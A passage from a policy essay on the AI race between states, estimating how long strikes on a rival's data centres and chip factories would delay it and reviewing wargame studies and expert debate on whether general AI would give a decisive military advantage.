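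The calculation uses a forecast in which China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. The European scenario's 15 per cent for 2031 is a share of gigawatts rather than computing power. Both projections are assumptions by individual modellers, so they don't show how much expert opinion varies, as a survey of forecasters would.

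In the model, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's chips once delays it very little, because it soon installs more than it lost. Attacking the chip factories instead causes a maximum delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes before the country has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both chips and factories causes a long delay even at later dates. The longest delays come from also destroying 90 per cent of new chips every month. Overall, the author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

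A simpler calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose a country's stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, the recent global rate. An attack on data centres destroys 90 per cent of the chips, and an attack on factories keeps production at a tenth of the planned level.

| Target | Delay in having today's number of chips | Delay in reaching five times that number |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 8 months | 2 months |
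| Chip factories | none | 2.2 years |
| Both | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Both, then 90% of all new chips | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |

These figures leave out gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, the delay from attacking both data centres and factories would fall from 2.4 years to ten months, because the attacked country would need fewer chips for the same result. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly after an attack, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

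A government could make up much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips. In the model, nine-tenths of them go to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses them only to develop AI. Suppose this developer had a tenth of the country's chips before the attack and used 37 per cent of them for customers, as in the model. That left 6.3 per cent of the national stock for developing AI. If the attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's chips, the developer gets nine-tenths of the rest, which is 9 per cent of the original stock. It then has about 40 per cent more compute for developing AI than before the attack. Almost every other user of AI in the country would have to do without it.

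In the model, such a takeover nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI might frighten Washington into concentrating its chips in a single project.

The most important assumption is probably that the attacked country keeps building at the planned pace. In the simpler calculation, if new chips arrived at half the planned rate after an attack on data centres, the delay in reaching five times today's number of chips would rise from two months to ten. The author concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for data centres that an enemy might bomb. The government could pay instead, but it would then take on an expense that private investors have so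 far borne.

The model also covers only attacks on chips and chip factories. The diagram of causes in *AI Sovereignty* adds electricity, water and skilled staff, each of which takes a different time to replace. An attacker might cause a longer delay by destroying grid equipment that takes years to arrive once ordered. But the diagram contains no estimates of these delays.

Even if the attack went well, the attacker would have taken an enormous risk for a few years' delay. It would have to destroy several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power, and the best time to hit the factories would be before anyone had proof that the danger was real. China would have the harder task because the United States has more sites and China's armed forces have less reach. The victim would probably move its surviving projects into secret, protected sites under military control, where they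 would be harder to watch and safety might matter less than speed.

### Tabletop exercises

Games capture how people react to each other, which the model leaves out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024 of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. Four teams play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two political actions and directs its AI research without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens.

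In the first tabletop version, players had scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power, but not for compute. They could still pursue chips through political actions, and they typically tried to collect compute, data and researchers. They also spied a great deal, and stealing finished models or secret algorithms was among the most common moves. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

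Players sometimes fought over Taiwan, which could disrupt the supply of chips. Such disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. This agrees with the strike model but supports it only weakly, because facilitators, too, had to decide how much a loss of chips should matter.

The rules also limit what the games can show about breadth and intensity. The number of competitors is fixed at the start, so the games cannot show whether expensive compute keeps states out. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, but they all followed the same simplified list of technologies. Testing whether scarcity makes players more aggressive would require otherwise identical games, some with plentiful chips and some with few, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed theirs mainly for teaching.

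The players were not typical of governments either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. None of the in-person games was in China, so most of those who played China's leaders were probably outsiders guessing how those leaders think. The findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

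RAND has run a larger series with players closer to power. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs about a virus created with AI, in which 119 people took part, including senior government officials.

The format is better for studying American decisions than for studying a race. In four runs about a robot insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, had players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response. A simulated national security adviser also led the discussion in the "Two Moonshots" exercise by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*. When all the players advise the same government, the exercise can show disagreements in Washington,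 but not how two governments might provoke each other into spending more or attacking.

### Whether experts expect a decisive advantage

The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects general AI to change the military balance less than many people think. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, but a quicker French and British reaction could have trapped the German army. Even the best plan an AI might have found could have failed.

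Weisiger thinks greater speed would also have limits. In Ukraine, new drones have led to new jammers and even simple nets. Armies quickly destroy any system that gives the enemy an advantage, so a state with general AI would depend on how fast its factories could replace lost equipment. If leaders accept this argument, they have little reason to hurry or to attack a rival's project. In the contest model, this corresponds to a smaller prize, so each state spends proportionally less on compute.

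His argument is strongest for land wars between well-equipped armies. He considers cyber attacks the most plausible exception, but expects air gaps, which keep critical computers off outside networks, to protect the most important systems. But the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, crossed an air gap on removable drives. It took skilled agencies a long time to prepare, though, and did not leave Iran defenceless.

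In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that general AI would not let a state safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and unpredictable movements. If he is right, even a huge advantage in compute would not let a state invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon is more worried that general AI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. A compute requirement would only delay this, as it would any other fixed capability.

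Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have achieved, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and misuse, because competitors neglect safety and security. If scarce compute slows development, it would reduce risk on Brundage's view but could increase it on Kreps's. But rivals can estimate how much training a state can do from the size of its data centres, so a compute requirement may both prolong the uncertain period and make states less uncertain during it.

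Karl Mueller stresses that beliefs about AI can matter more than its actual capabilities. Even if Weisiger and Fearon are right, a government might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Mueller suggests that states can discourage such attacks by protecting or hiding their facilities, threatening retaliation, or reassuring rivals, for instance by being more open. Moving chips underground makes them harder to destroy, but it conflicts with openness because it gives rivals less evidence that no decisive breakthrough is near.
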